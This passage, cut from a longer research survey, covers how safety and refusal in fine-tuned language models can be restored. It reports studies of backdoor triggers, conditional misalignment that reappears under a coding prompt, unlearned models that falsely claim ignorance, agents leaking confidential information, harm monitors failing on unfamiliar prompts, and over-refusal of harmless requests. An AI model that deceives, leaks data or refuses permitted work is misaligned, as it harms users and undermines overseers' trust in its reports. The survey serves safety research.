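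Choosing the documents with the highest individual scores works badly because they tend to be alike. Suppose the update is (1, 1), two near-identical documents each give a step of (3, 1), and a third gives (0.5, 2.5). The similar documents score 4 each and the third scores 3. But the similar pair adds up to (6, 2), which points in a different direction from the update, while one of them plus the third gives (3.5, 3.5), which points in the same direction. Summing the individual scores would still favour the similar pair, so SELECT adds documents one at a time and takes account of those already chosen.

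Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million weights, on three classification tasks. For each task, they selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on them. The table shows each new model's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Random passages | Highest individual scores | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 65.6 | 48.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
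| DBPedia (14 categories) | 40.2 | 20.5 | 59.9 | 88.0 |
| IMDB (positive or negative reviews) | 55.2 | 53.2 | 63.8 | 80.9 |

SELECT closed 64% of the gap between random and true data on AG News, but only 41% on DBPedia and 33% on IMDB. The pool of documents has to contain relevant text. When it contained only film reviews, accuracy on AG News was 36.3%. The tests also used a validation set to decide which version of the new model to keep, and someone with no data wouldn't have one.

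A second experiment used two Llama-3.2 models fine-tuned on web documents from the MS MARCO collection. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model with 3 billion weights had a perplexity of 3.31 with random documents, 2.30 with SELECT and 2.01 with the true data. The model with 1 billion weights had 4.15, 2.61 and 2.15. On this smaller model, just choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, almost as good as SELECT.

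The selected documents were useful substitutes, but they weren't much closer in meaning to the originals than random passages were. For AG News, the distance was 1.07 for the selected documents and 1.11 for random passages. To check this measure, Morris and colleagues replaced selected documents with true examples, and the distance fell to 0.685.

SELECT could find stand-ins for the medical or legal examples used in the later fine-tuning, because that fine-tuning produced the update from the aligned ancestor to the damaged model. Someone could then fine-tune the ancestor again, with gentler settings and safety examples mixed in. Finding stand-ins for the safety data itself would require the checkpoints from before and after alignment, and anyone who has both can already calculate a chat vector, which takes far less computation. Alignment also often includes training on human preferences,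 but the experiments covered only ordinary training on text.

### Recovering proportions and topics

A less ambitious aim is to learn how much of the training data came from each source. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate this from the two checkpoints and a set of labelled examples from the same sources. They average the checkpoints at 15 points between the original and fine-tuned weights. At each point, if v is the remaining distance to the fine-tuned weights and g is the gradient on an example, the example's score is

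m = (−g·v) / ‖v‖.

A source whose examples score highly probably made up a large share of the training data. WARP turns the average scores into proportions using either a fixed formula or a small network trained on models fine-tuned on known mixtures.

With the trained network, the estimated shares were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, both small models by current standards. Assuming equal shares gave an average error of 15.4 points. A simpler method, which counts the examples whose loss fell most during fine-tuning, was off by 6.3 and 14.1 points. The fixed formula's lowest errors were 8.6 and 12.7 points, so it did worse than the simpler method on BERT, although the paper says the formula beat every baseline.

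The "sources" in these tests were the categories of a labelled dataset, such as four news topics, and each test needed 2,500 labelled examples. An error of 10 points is also too large to distinguish a training mix with 5% safety examples from one with none. Even an exact proportion wouldn't show which requests the developer wanted the model to refuse.

*Diff Mining* (2026) needs no examples from the original sources. It runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same texts, subtracts their scores for each possible next token, and ranks the tokens by how much fine-tuning favoured them. The ranking can show what the fine-tuning was about, but it doesn't recover the training examples.

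### Letting an aligned model write the examples

Generative replay uses a model's own output in place of its lost training data. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) apply it to safety in *GR-SAP*. They give an aligned model a conversation in which the user says the model refused a request about, for example, theft, and asks it to repeat the request. They also write the first few words of the reply, and the model completes the sentence by inventing a request. They do this 512 times for each of 38 topics, remove duplicates and irrelevant requests, and have the model answer the rest.

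WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, then checks the answers. If it flags one as unsafe, Fang and colleagues tell the model that the request is harmful, ask it to refuse, and use the refusal as the training example. The whole process takes about 13 minutes on one graphics card. The examples make up 10% of the data in the next fine-tuning.

Without the classifier, replay can only copy the model that writes the examples. For each request x, training on its answers y minimises

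−Σ P_writer(y | x) · log P_new(y | x),

which is smallest when the new model gives every answer the same probability as the writer did. If the writer refuses a certain request 90% of the time and q is the new model's refusal rate, the loss is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q), and its minimum is at q = 0.9. The new model learns the writer's mistakes along with its refusals.

The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fit this argument. Before fine-tuning, 3.7% of its answers to four sets of harmful requests were unsafe. After fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, the average was 6.3%. Mixing in the model's unedited examples gave 5.9%, leaving out those WildGuard flagged gave 5.0%, and replacing them with refusals gave 0.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from WildGuard's judgement, since the model could already write the refusals once told that a request was harmful. WildGuard also judged the final tests,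 which may make the method look better than it is.

Unedited replay was enough for OLMo-2, which was already very safe. Its rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.60% to 0.95% after ordinary fine-tuning but was 0.55% with replay. OLMo-2 is also the only one of the four models whose developers published the original safety data, and mixing in that data gave 0.60%. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the replayed requests scored 0.46 against the original ones and the replayed answers scored 0.65. Three public datasets averaged 0.29 for requests and 0.24 for answers. The replayed data is thus closer to the original than the public datasets are, but a score of 0.46 hardly fits the paper's assumption that the difference is minimal.

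Fang and colleagues used replay to prevent damage, so the model that generated the replay examples was always intact. Repairing a model that is already damaged would require its ancestor to generate them, unless the damaged model could do so with a classifier to catch its mistakes. That might work because many damaged models can still refuse, but the experiments did not test it.

### Public safety sets can make things worse

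With public datasets, a user doesn't need an aligned writer to produce the safety data. BeaverTails has 333,963 question-and-answer pairs in 14 categories of harm, labelled separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF records which of two answers is safer, so a user can train on that one, though it may still be harmful if both answers are bad.

Fang and colleagues tested BeaverTails and another public dataset, AEGIS, as replacements for the lost safety data, after removing the answers labelled unsafe. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning on five ordinary tasks.

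| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | AEGIS | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 31.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.4 | 16.4 | 11.8 | 42.2 | 10.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 45.5 | 12.8 | 43.4 | 13.7 |

Using BeaverTails as the safety data made three of the four models much less safe than using no safety data. Fang and colleagues blame noisy examples. Another likely reason is that a "safe" answer can go along with a dubious request in a harmless way instead of refusing it, which teaches the model to start answering.

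An experiment in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* supports this second explanation. The researchers took about 3,000 BeaverTails questions with unsafe answers and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers as refusals, which cost about 70 cents. Mixing these refusals into fine-tuning led to fewer successful attacks than mixing in BeaverTails' own safe answers, regardless of how many examples were used. The questions in a public dataset may therefore be more useful than its answers.

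### How few examples bring refusal back

The same researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions mixed with varying numbers of safety examples. With no safety examples, about 58% of attacks from the SALAD-Bench test succeeded. The table shows the attack success rate for different numbers of safety examples.

| Safety examples | 50 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
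| Chosen at random | 50.7 | 27.4 | 14.4 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Refusals only, spread evenly over kinds of harm | 46.9 | 20.4 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 6.3 |

Most of the safety gain came from the first 250 examples, and careful selection helped most with around 150 examples. Beyond a few hundred, extra examples improved safety little, while over-refusal on XSTest kept rising.

Far fewer examples may be enough if the model was once aligned and is trained on them after the damage. *Safety at One Shot* trains a damaged model for ten passes on a single example, which pairs a question about how to bypass system security checks with a short refusal. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

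| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

All three models refused more than they originally did, so the single example did more than restore the old policy. OpenAI's service requires at least ten examples. After GPT-4.1 had been fine-tuned on database queries, ten examples reduced its rate from 12.4% to zero.

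The choice of example matters. On a damaged Llama-2, three general refusals each brought the rate from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4% and one about financial advice at 15.2%. The search for the published example used harmful requests, task data and the aligned ancestor, but other people can reuse the example without repeating the search.

*Safety at One Shot* explains the result by the shape of the gradient. For one refusal, 20 directions account for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared size. This is unsurprising, because a weight matrix's gradient on one text can't have more independent directions than the text has tokens. Better evidence is that the main directions for one general refusal overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those for a set of refusals. But the overlap would also be high if the larger set covered a great many directions.

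The result fits the idea that fine-tuning breaks a connection and leaves the knowledge of harm in place. It is harder to reconcile with the backdoor tests. Training on one refusal cut the success rate of triggered requests from 92.7% to zero on Llama, but Iwahana and colleagues found that ordinary refusal training left most of their backdoors working. The two groups planted their backdoors differently, so success against one backdoor is weak evidence of success against another.

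The papers also disagree about how much the repair harms performance on the new tasks. *Safety at One Shot* reports almost no loss, but in the *HyperSafe* tests the same method made Llama much less accurate. In the *Safety at One Shot* tests, adding more safety examples reduced task performance and improved safety little further. Those tests didn't include harmless requests that look dangerous, so it remains unknown whether training on one refusal makes the model refuse too often.

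### Small sets with a lot of help

A small number of examples can hide a larger amount of supervision. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used only 30 prompts, half of them harmful, to repair VibeThinker-3B, a model trained to reason at length. There were no target answers. In each round, their method, ESPG, made 30 randomly altered copies of the model, had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the copies' answers, and moved the weights towards the better copies:

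θ_next = θ + α·ĝ − α·λ·(θ − θ_start).

Here ĝ is the direction that improves the grades, α is the step size, and the last term pulls the weights back towards their starting values to protect the model's reasoning. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.5% of the model VibeThinker was made from. The score on 200 maths problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without that last term, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8%.

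The 30 prompts led to 90,000 graded answers over the full run, so most of the supervision came from Claude's judgement. Claude also judged the final test. Latif and colleagues repaired one model with one random seed and did not measure over-refusal.

The aligned ancestor can supply much of the supervision instead. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, combine 330 harmful question-and-answer pairs with two checkpoints, one from before alignment and one from after. At each position in a harmful answer, they find the 100 tokens that the unaligned model favours most compared with the aligned one, and train the damaged model to give them smaller scores. They also train it to match a teacher whose token scores are

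1.2·(aligned scores) − 0.2·(unaligned scores),

which slightly exaggerates what alignment changed.

Fine-tuning on Dolly raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers from 1.4% to 25.5%, and the repair reduced it to 1.0%. The repair roughly recovered the original model's behavior, including its weaknesses. When an attacker wrote the beginning of a harmful answer and let the model continue, the attack succeeded 44.5% of the time on the repaired model and 47.4% on the original. Bach and colleagues found that general abilities mostly held up, but they did not test whether the repaired model refused harmless requests.

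### Reversing broad misalignment

Besides damaging refusal, fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that further training on a small number of correct answers suppresses this, even if the answers come from a different field than the bad examples. It also warns that other kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to reverse.

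New examples seem to restore safety better than the ancestor's activations alone. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering it with an honesty vector from the aligned model reduced the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the version of the method.

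However, a model can pass the usual tests after such retraining and still misbehave elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but when a system prompt about coding preceded them, it gave substantially misaligned answers to two of them. The coding prompt works much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody planted it on purpose.

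Some of the apparent recovery may also be a change in style. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, and found that the rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. A convincing test of this kind of repair therefore needs training answers of similar length in both stages, and test prompts that resemble the data that caused the damage.

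## What cannot be restored without new supervision

Training on a few new examples of refusals can repair a damaged model, but someone has to decide what the model should refuse. A repair that uses only the weights must be made without that decision. How much this matters depends on whether the aim is to restore an old policy or create a new one.

### One model, two owners

Suppose a hospital and a school have downloaded the same damaged model. The hospital wants it to answer questions about fatal drug doses, because its pharmacists need to know which doses to avoid, while the school wants it to refuse. Both run the same repair, which takes only the weights W as input and returns new weights R(W). Since both start with the same W, they get the same R(W), and one of them gets the wrong behaviour.

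Randomness doesn't help. If the repaired model answers with probability p, the hospital gets what it wants with probability p and the school with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so any change in p that helps one owner hurts the other by the same amount. The argument doesn't depend on how weights encode refusal, so a better understanding of neural networks wouldn't remove this limit.

This limit assumes that the repair has no input besides the weights. If the aligned ancestor is also available, the repaired model can be trained to refuse whatever the ancestor refused. That target is well defined even for requests nobody has thought of yet, because anyone can run the ancestor on them and see what it does. A shared default can also settle many cases. Hospitals and schools both want a model to refuse to help build a bomb, so a repair tool with that standard built in works for both, though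 its developer had to supply the standard.

The weights of a fine-tuned model and its ancestor are enough to restore the ancestor's policy, but not to show which changes to that policy were intended. Suppose a hospital trained its model to discuss fatal doses and accidentally weakened its refusals about weapons. The update ΔW contains both changes, so returning fully to the ancestor's policy would undo both. Another owner could have the same update and want neither change.

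### Choosing a repair's strength

Even with a clear target, most repairs require someone to choose settings, such as λ for averaging, α for a safety vector, or the rank and layers of an edit. Researchers usually choose them by testing the model on prompts.

A full-strength repair without calibration can make a model worse. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library that runs many repairs under the same tests, reports an example. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. The repair lowered the refusal rate further, to 13.5%, and reduced the score for clinical ability to 20.7%.

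They also compared three kinds of repair: adding a safety vector, repeating the fine-tuning from the original model with a constraint that protects safety, and training the damaged model against harmful answers. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests refused across seven benchmarks.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Original | Fine-tuned | Safety vector | Constrained retraining | Training against harm |
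|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

The vector raised the lightly damaged maths model's refusal rate well above its original level but left the other three models below theirs. It also depended on supervision, since Seth and colleagues made it from a model trained on human preferences. The two training methods did better on the badly damaged models. However, the average doesn't include harmless requests, so a figure of 99% may partly reflect a model that refuses too much.

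The right strength can lie in a narrow range. *Safety at One Shot* tested a safety correction at different strengths on a damaged Llama-2 and found that it worked best between about 1.0 and 1.2. In *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026), which merges image classifiers, task arithmetic scored far lower at the obvious default strength of 1 than at the best strength, which varied by task.

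Steering has the same problem. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) calls the choice of steering strength, α, "largely heuristic" and proposes finding the largest α that doesn't make the text degenerate, then searching below it for the strongest effect at an acceptable loss of quality. Both steps require running the model on text. The sign of α also needs checking, because *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which some steering vectors had the opposite of the intended effect.

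### A cut-off calculated from the weights

The best attempt to avoid such testing is DG-Hard, which Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, designed to recover abilities lost in fine-tuning. They assume that an update consists of a few strong directions that carry the new skill, plus random noise from training on small batches. The singular values of a purely random matrix stay below a predictable limit. The median singular value therefore gives an estimate of the noise, and for a square matrix the best cut-off is

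τ = 2.858 × median singular value.

DG-Hard removes every direction whose singular value is below τ, a threshold that depends on the median singular value. If the singular values are 12, 5, 1.4, 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the median is 1, and only the directions with values of 12 and 5 remain. The method needs the ancestor model but no prompts, and it has no setting to tune.

Abro and Tahir fully fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each. On tests where fine-tuning had lowered the score, DG-Hard recovered an average of 81% of the loss, compared with 76% for averaging with the ancestor. On tests where fine-tuning had raised the score, DG-Hard kept 73% of the gain, compared with 56% for averaging. They also measured how often six of the fine-tuned models refused requests. Each cell gives the percentage of requests refused by the original, fine-tuned and repaired models.

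| Model and fine-tuning task | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Harmless requests (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, Winogrande | 96.0 / 81.0 / 94.5 | 2.8 / 0.8 / 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, WikiQA | 97.0 / 100.0 / 97.0 | 2.8 / 15.6 / 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MedQA | 95.0 / 99.5 / 91.5 | 2.0 / 4.4 / 1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Winogrande | 88.0 / 75.5 / 84.0 | 8.0 / 3.6 / 5.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WikiQA | 87.5 / 84.5 / 87.5 | 7.6 / 4.4 / 6.8 |
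| Llama-3.2-3B, MedQA | 87.5 / 79.0 / 84.0 | 7.6 / 4.0 / 5.2 |

This is good evidence that a formula can set a repair's strength. The repair recovered most of the lost refusals, and on Qwen's WikiQA model it also removed most of the new over-refusal. But the damage was mild, and the repaired Qwen model for MedQA refused fewer harmful requests than either of the models it came from, which someone would notice only by testing it on harmful prompts.

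DG-Hard sets its cut-off from the median singular value, so it removes nothing from a low-rank adapter. A rank-16 adapter for a matrix of width 4,096 has 4,080 singular values equal to zero, which makes both the median and the cut-off zero. DG-Hard would also keep any strong direction that weakens refusal, because it selects directions only by size.

Other methods come from research on merging several models into one. *Weight Weaving* (Chaves, Valle and Avila, 2025) points out that many papers tune λ on the same data they use for the final test. Its method instead calculates the merged weights at many values of λ and pools them, for instance by averaging. This improved average accuracy by up to 15.9 points over a fixed λ of 1, though only on image models. For a single update and values from 0.1 to 1.0, plain averaging is equivalent to using a λ of about 0.59, so the result depends on the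 range someone picked.

*CORAM* (2026) uses the rule λ = κ√N, where N is the number of merged models and κ is a constant. In one test, the rule scored 42.6, compared with 42.8 for the best λ. But κ came from tests on other models, and one family of models needed a different κ. According to *Model Merging* (2026), a method based on singular vectors depends so little on its scaling factor that it can be used without validation data. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) finds, however, that careful tuning improves methods with coefficients, and that data can improve even methods without them.

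### Knowledge that refusal hides

A model can refuse every question about making a virus more infectious and still contain the answers. Refusal scores don't measure whether that knowledge is present, and restoring refusal doesn't remove it. Unlearning methods are meant to remove it. They need a forget set, which is text or questions about the unwanted subject, and usually a second set of material the model should retain.

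In most tests, knowledge remains in the model after attempts to remove it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used several common methods to reduce Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a set of facts to zero, then trained the model on 10% or 30% of those facts. Its accuracy on the rest recovered substantially. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model so that it no longer produced a planted secret. A probe could still detect the secret perfectly in the edited model, and one to three training steps on the secret made the model produce it again.

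*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B from which unlearning had supposedly removed hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. A version made with RMU, which redirects the activations that hazardous text produces, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and a variant regained 30. Some versions regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general behaviour.

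Results differ on whether harmless fine-tuning also brings forgotten knowledge back. *Erase or Hide?* found that it did in most models. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that unrelated examples did not restore the knowledge, although a few examples about hazardous biology also restored forgotten knowledge of computer security. The studies used different methods and kinds of facts.

Better unlearning may still be possible. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) targets the minor components of a model's activations as well as the main ones. Relearning attacks recovered less knowledge from these models, even compared with models that had shown equally little of it before the attack.

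Filtering the pretraining data works much better, because the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering did not reduce the models' other abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, while earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

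Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined such prompts with fine-tuning. Filtering also requires its own supervision. A language model extracted the list of terms used for filtering from 24,453 documents, and the classifier for a less strict filter was trained on 198,184 labelled documents.

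In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered data for safety more broadly and added 100 billion tokens of synthetic safety text. These and other measures reduced the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. Someone who has only a finished model cannot benefit from them without training a new one.

### Admitting ignorance

An unlearned model's reply of "I don't know" may hide knowledge the model still has. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned to give this reply can do so often while keeping much of what it was supposed to forget. Ordinary fine-tuning can have the opposite effect, making a model invent answers to unanswerable questions.

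*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. Probes fitted to the original model could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned one. Training for 60 steps on examples of honest behaviour restored much of the model's honesty. As with refusal, fine-tuning seems to have left the model's representation of whether a question is answerable in place, but weakened its effect on the answer.

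Their repair restores selected neurons to the ancestor's values. From labelled examples, it estimates how much each neuron matters for honesty and for the new task, then ranks neurons by

s_honesty · log(s_honesty / s_task).

A neuron that scores 4 for honesty and 1 for the task gets a ranking score of about 5.5, while one that scores 4 for both gets zero. The method restores the highest-ranked neurons in the layers that fine-tuning changed most, then adjusts them to work with the neurons that keep their fine-tuned values.

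Shi and colleagues report that this recovered 33% of the lost honesty. A useful measure is how much more often a model declines unanswerable questions than answerable ones. On questions about things that don't exist, this gap grew from 14 to 36 points, and accuracy on the fine-tuning task barely changed. On FalseQA, whose questions contain false assumptions, the gap shrank from 23 to 18 points.

The paper's main score, F1, nevertheless rose from 56.5 to 68.3 on FalseQA. If half of the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines every question scores 66.7, so a general reluctance to answer may account for much of the improvement.

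The repair needs the ancestor model and small labelled datasets for both honesty and the task. Restoring calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, would also require labelled questions. If a model is 80% confident in a group of answers, nobody can tell from the weights alone whether 80% of them are true.

### Agents that rarely refused in the first place

Agents are models that act through tools such as a web browser. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), Hahm, Min and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing. The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning.

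| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 / 22.4 | 23.8 / 61.9 | 31.7 / 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5 / 17.0 | 27.0 / 54.0 | 3.2 / 4.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.0 / 7.3 | 14.3 / 57.1 | 3.2 / 12.7 |

Fine-tuning made Llama refuse fewer harmful tasks, but GLM and Qwen had refused almost none to begin with. After fine-tuning, GLM and Qwen refused slightly more harmful tasks but also completed more of them, presumably because they had become better at using a browser. Restoring the original refusal rate would hardly help these two models, because they need to refuse harmful tasks far more often than they did before fine-tuning.

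The agents already seem to have the representation they need to refuse harmful tasks. Hahm and colleagues trained probes that separated harmful from harmless tasks, and adding a probe's direction to the activations made the agents refuse. Starting every reply with "I can't" made the Llama agent refuse all the harmful web tasks, but also cut its success on ordinary web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then had a language model propose 100 other openings and tested each on a small set of harmful and harmless tasks. The best openings raised the refusal rate for harmful web tasks by an average of 68 percentage points and reduced success on ordinary tasks by only about 2. Choosing these one-sentence openings required tasks that someone had sorted into harmful and harmless and scored.

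Agents sometimes misbehave without receiving a harmful request, and a refusal test wouldn't detect this because there is no request to refuse. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested whether a model working as an agent would leak confidential information to serve a goal implied by its situation. The original Llama-3.3-70B did so in 4.6% of tests. After fine-tuning on tool-use examples that included harmful actions, the rate was about 24%, and removing those actions from the examples made no real difference. Fine-tuning on examples created to be benign from the start still raised the rate to 15.5%.

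New safety training doesn't necessarily cover such cases either. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) splits a harmful aim into fragments, so that the model has to work out what the user wants. Two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model refused every harmful request stated directly but refused less reliably when the aim was split up. They also refused 41% and 36% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 1.6%. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) finds that broad misalignment occupies only a few directions in the activations of models that process images, but both repairs it tests, benign fine-tuning and steering, require new data.

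### A rule the original model never followed

Seth and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to help assess credit risk. They then tested whether it refused to break fair-lending rules, and whether it justified decisions by citing characteristics such as sex or religion. The table gives the results in percent, except for the quality of the lending decisions, which is scored from 0 to 1.

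| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Unfair lending refused | Biased justifications | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5 | 8.3 | 66.7 | 0.341 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 0.524 |
| Repaired | 93.5 | 4.2 | 91.7 | 0.616 |
| Repaired and steered | 97.5 | 8.3 | 83.3 | 0.622 |

The repair made general refusal better than in the original model, but the repaired model still almost never refused requests for unfair lending. The original refused only 8.3% of them, so a perfect restoration would have done no better. All the fair-lending figures are multiples of 1/24, which suggests the test had 24 prompts. If so, the repair added one refusal and steering added another. A bank that looked only at general refusal scores would have concluded that the repaired model was safer than the original.

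The model surely represents sex and religion, but those representations don't determine which uses of them a lending rule forbids. Someone has to supply the rule and then cases to test it on. Neither the damaged model nor its ancestor could contain what was decided in a law passed after training.

### How much an untrained model already has

However, the missing information may be very small. The hospital and the school disagree about one kind of request, and if the model already recognises such requests, one sentence could tell it how to respond to them. Even models without any safety training seem to recognise many harmful requests.

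Base models have learned to predict text but have had no chat training. In the forum post *Base LLMs refuse too*, three base models refused an average of 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. Adding a refusal direction to the base models' activations raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%. In the discussion below the post, a further test of Pythia 12B found a refusal rate of 13%, which rose to 100% with a two-sentence prompt that described a polite and helpful assistant and didn't mention safety.

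*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) supports the same conclusion. When an aligned model and its base model both had to start their answers with a refusal phrase, the difference in safety between them became much smaller.

Some of these refusals reflect a lack of ability rather than safety. Many of Pythia's were what the post calls "incompetent refusals", in which a model says it doesn't understand or doesn't know how. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which an untuned model appeared to refuse all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa because it couldn't write the language well enough to be harmful. A judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts.

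Base models may also have picked up safety training indirectly. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and web text from after 2022 contains refusals written by ChatGPT. But LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the harmful requests, and its training data is older than ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's refusals can't be the only reason base models refuse. However, LLaMA 1's refusals were blunter than those of its chat version, and removing the refusal direction did not stop them.

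*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang et al., 2026) looked for the parts of base models responsible for refusal. It trained a mask to select a small set of MLP neurons that would produce refusals by themselves, while the rest of the network complied. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were enough. Among the complete base models, Llama-3-8B refused 48% of harmful requests, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. Using the selected neurons alone raised the refusal rate to 100%, and removing them reduced it to zero.

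Yu and colleagues found strong evidence that refusal exists before alignment, but weaker evidence that the refusal neurons recognise harm, since a network that refused everything would also score 100%. Separate searches found sets of neurons that overlapped by only 26%, so there is no single refusal circuit to switch on. Yu and colleagues also needed examples of refusals and harmful answers to find the neurons, and more safety data to strengthen them.

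A model's representation of harm can also be unreliable. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 38 ways of reading harmfulness from the activations of 15 chat models. The signal at the end of the request was largely independent of whether the model refused, which supports the idea that recognition and refusal are separate. But the signal was less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. On those prompts, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked harm better than Latent Guard, an established method that reads activations, on every model. An instruction that relies on this signal may therefore work for obvious cases and fail for unusual ones.

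A short instruction can still repair a model very well, but it does so by supplying the missing decision. Abu Shairah and colleagues brought out refusals in the uncensored Dolphin models with a system prompt that tells the model to refuse requests related to drugs or unsafe medical advice. That prompt would suit the school but not the hospital.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a published cybersecurity model that had no dedicated safety training. Its developers added a system prompt, which improved safety in their internal tests, but anyone who runs the model can change the prompt. They strongly recommend using a separate filter too, rather than relying on the prompt alone. Adding Llama Guard, a filter trained on labelled examples of harm, raised the refusal rate for malicious requests to nearly 100%.

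## Deployed models whose training data is out of reach

Whether these limits matter in practice depends on how many people run a model without its training data and what else they have. They may know which aligned model it was derived from, or have only a weights file with a made-up name.

### Who lacks the data

Most people who download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy, can't get the data it was trained on. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), annotators read the documentation of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads from Hugging Face. The table gives the percentage of downloads that went to each kind of model.

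| | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data available | 79.3 | 58.5 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Data described but not available | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Data not disclosed | 9.8 | 23.4 | 31.6 | 43.1 |
| No licence documented | 17.3 | 29.5 | 27.7 | 31.2 |

These figures cover all models, including those that only classify text or pictures. These classifiers made up most of the downloads in the early years, when models were more open, so the share for chat models may be even lower. Fully open models such as OLMo-2, whose developers published even the safety examples, are the exception.

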